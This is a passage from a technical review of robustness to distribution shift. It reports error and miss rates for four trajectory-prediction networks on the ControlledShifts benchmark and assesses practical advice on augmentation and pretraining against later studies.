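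The method that did best on the preference data was different from the one that did best on image classification. Self-driving cars provide another test, since they have to predict how nearby vehicles and people will move. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) created three shifts from about 45,000 scenes in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and held out about 15% of the scenes for testing in each shift.

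One test set contains the scenes with the most road users that do not affect the car's behaviour, with those road users removed. Another contains the scenes with the highest safety-risk scores. The last contains road layouts unlike those in training. The table shows the results of four transformer networks on each. Final error is the distance in metres between the true final position and the closest of six predictions. The miss rate is the percentage of scenes in which no prediction came close enough.

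| Network | Error, road users removed | Error, risky scenes | Error, new layouts | Misses, road users removed | Misses, risky scenes | Misses, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.94 | 2.36 | 2.93 | 53.5 | 37.8 | 49.8 |
| AutoBot | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.46 | 51.0 | 44.1 | 41.0 |
| MTR | 3.93 | 3.52 | 3.49 | 50.1 | 42.0 | 43.9 |
| SceneTransformer | 5.45 | 4.14 | 4.56 | 65.9 | 51.4 | 55.3 |

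The networks rank in the same order by final error under all three shifts and under a random split of the scenes, but a different network has the best miss rate under each shift. So whether the ranking changes depends on the measure as well as the shift. AutoBot had the lowest collision rate in every test, although Wayformer had the lowest final error.

The size of the drop in accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a method here, as it is with images. AutoBot's final error was 36.6% higher on new road layouts than on familiar ones, while MTR's was 7.6% higher. AutoBot was still slightly more accurate on the new layouts because it had been much more accurate on the familiar ones.

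Navarro and colleagues compared architectures, so these results are only indirect evidence about robustness methods. They also trained each network only once per shift, so another run could change the order of networks with similar miss rates.

### Four practical tips and the later evidence

Wiles and colleagues gave practitioners four tips:

- Use heuristic augmentation if it imitates real variation in the data.
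- If it does not help, learn the augmentation from the data.
- Use pretraining.
- Expect only limited gains from more complex methods.

The advice on pretraining has held up best. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy consistently improved when they pretrained on ImageNet-21K instead of the smaller ImageNet, and improved again with SWAG, a still larger pretraining set. Liu and colleagues found that on Camelyon17, the choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of training algorithm. But CLIP's results on drawings show that much of the benefit can come from pretraining data that already includes the shifted cases, so for specialised images the contents of the pretraining data may matter more than the quantity.

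Wiles and colleagues left open whether pretraining without labels would help. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining with labels was better in most of their experiments, but Liu and colleagues got their best results on satellite images with MAE, which uses no labels. A user with unusual images has good reason to try both kinds of pretraining.

The tip on heuristic augmentation depends on whether the augmentation resembles the expected shift. Mintun and colleagues found that augmentations helped more when they resembled the test corruption. A user also needs to test the augmentation on the network they intend to use. In Jeon and colleagues' study, augmentation performed worse than a plain ResNet-18 on Camelyon17 unless the networks were pretrained. Wiles and colleagues themselves describe choosing augmentations without trying every combination as an open problem.

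There is less later evidence for learned augmentation. Alavi's work on editing out misleading cues supports it, though less strongly when a generative model made the edits. Learned augmentation makes most sense when a known attribute causes a spurious correlation and someone can check that the edited images still match their labels.

The warning about complex methods is still reasonable for domain-generalization algorithms, and the limits of fixed constraints support it in theory. But some simple forms of reweighting work better than the warning implies. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, retraining only the last layer on balanced data gave large gains, though only under spurious correlation and class imbalance. A user can add this step after pretraining and augmentation.
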